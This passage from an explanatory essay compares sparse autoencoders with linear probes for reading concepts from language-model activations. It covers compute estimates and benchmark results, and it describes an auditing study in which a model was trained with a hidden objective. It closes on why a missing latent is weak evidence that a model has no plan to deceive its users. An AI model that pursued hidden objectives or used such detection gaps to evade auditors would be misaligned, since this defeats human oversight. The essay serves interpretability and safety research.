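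If selecting text makes a subject 100 times more common in the training data, the threshold rule implies that ten million latents per layer could cover that subject as well as a billion would without selection, using a ten-thousandth of the compute. Training them would still take about 25 billion tokens at the ratio of tokens to latents used for GPT-4, and that much text may not exist on a narrow subject. Synthetic text could help, but only with the concepts it covers.

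Training a specialized SAE for every subject would bring back much of the original problem, because each SAE would have to learn the common features again. A hundred such SAEs would amount to a mixture of experts in which people, rather than a router, decide how to divide the text.

### Looking for one chosen concept

Someone who already knows what to look for may not need a dictionary at all. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on activations from labelled examples. It computes

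w · x + b

and reports that the property is present if the result is above zero. The vector w has one entry for each entry of the activation x, so a probe for a model with D = 10,000 has 10,001 parameters. Most of the compute goes into running the language model on the examples. Even for a model that uses a trillion parameters per token, a million tokens of examples take only 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than a billionth of the compute for a billion latents per layer. As Shi and colleagues point out, a successful probe shows that a property can be read from the activations, which is weaker than showing that the model uses it.

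In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a comparison of SAEs and linear probes for detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. The linear probe was almost perfect, even on prompts unlike those used to train it. A probe on a single SAE latent fit the training examples poorly. A probe on about 20 latents fit them well but did clearly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts. SAEs trained further on chat data closed about half of the gap. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions also did worse than one trained on the original activations, so the SAE had lost some of the relevant information. After these and other disappointing results, the team gave basic research on SAEs a lower priority.

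Tests on more tasks support the same conclusion. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) used 113 classification tasks, some made harder with scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled examples, and found that SAE probes had no consistent advantage over simpler methods. In Goodfire's experiments, also on 113 tasks, probes on Gemma's original activations scored 0.926, while probes on SAE latents scored between 0.775 and 0.792 across a 16-fold range of widths. The SAE probes could use at most five latents, which partly explains their lower scores. But the scores didn't rise with width, as they should have if the main problem had been too few latents in the dictionary.

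Researchers who still use SAEs reply that such tests leave out what SAEs do best, which is to reveal properties that nobody had thought to label, such as an unexpected pattern in a dataset. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument. To train a probe, someone first has to choose a property and label examples of it. Researchers can use an SAE to find a new property, then collect examples and train a probe for it.

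*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Anthropic, 2025) is closer to how such a search might work in practice. The researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective, and three of four teams that didn't know the objective found it. The teams used SAEs along with other methods, such as searching the training data, so the result doesn't show how much the SAEs contributed. Google DeepMind also continued to work on SAEs, releasing Gemma Scope 2 nine months after its change of priorities.

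### Which uses need a complete dictionary

An incomplete dictionary can be enough for discovery, because a latent can be useful even if many others are missing. It can also be enough for steering a model with a latent that researchers have already found and tested. Detecting a known property doesn't require a dictionary. Tracing how a model answered one prompt requires only the features that mattered for that answer, though missing features can still leave large gaps. Anthropic reported that its circuit-tracing method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried.

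A claim that something is absent is much harder to support. Suppose researchers search a dictionary for a latent that represents a plan to deceive the model's users, and find none. The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet lacked latents for about 40% of the London boroughs, although the model knew them all. If the plan would be as easy to find as a borough, and the researchers began with a 50% belief that the model represents it, finding no latent should lower that belief only to 29%. A rarer representation would be easier to miss, so finding no latent should lower the belief even less.

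Finding a related latent wouldn't settle the question either. Templeton and colleagues warn that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different. A model that understands stories about deception probably represents deception in some form.

If researchers name a single property in advance and have good examples of what it would look like, a probe's failure to find it may be better evidence of absence than a missing latent. A probe can still miss a property that the model represents nonlinearly. A broader claim, such as that a model has no dangerous objectives of any kind, covers properties that nobody has named. To support that claim with a dictionary, researchers would need one that includes every relevant feature, however rare, and would also have to rule out objectives that the model represents only as combinations of ordinary features.
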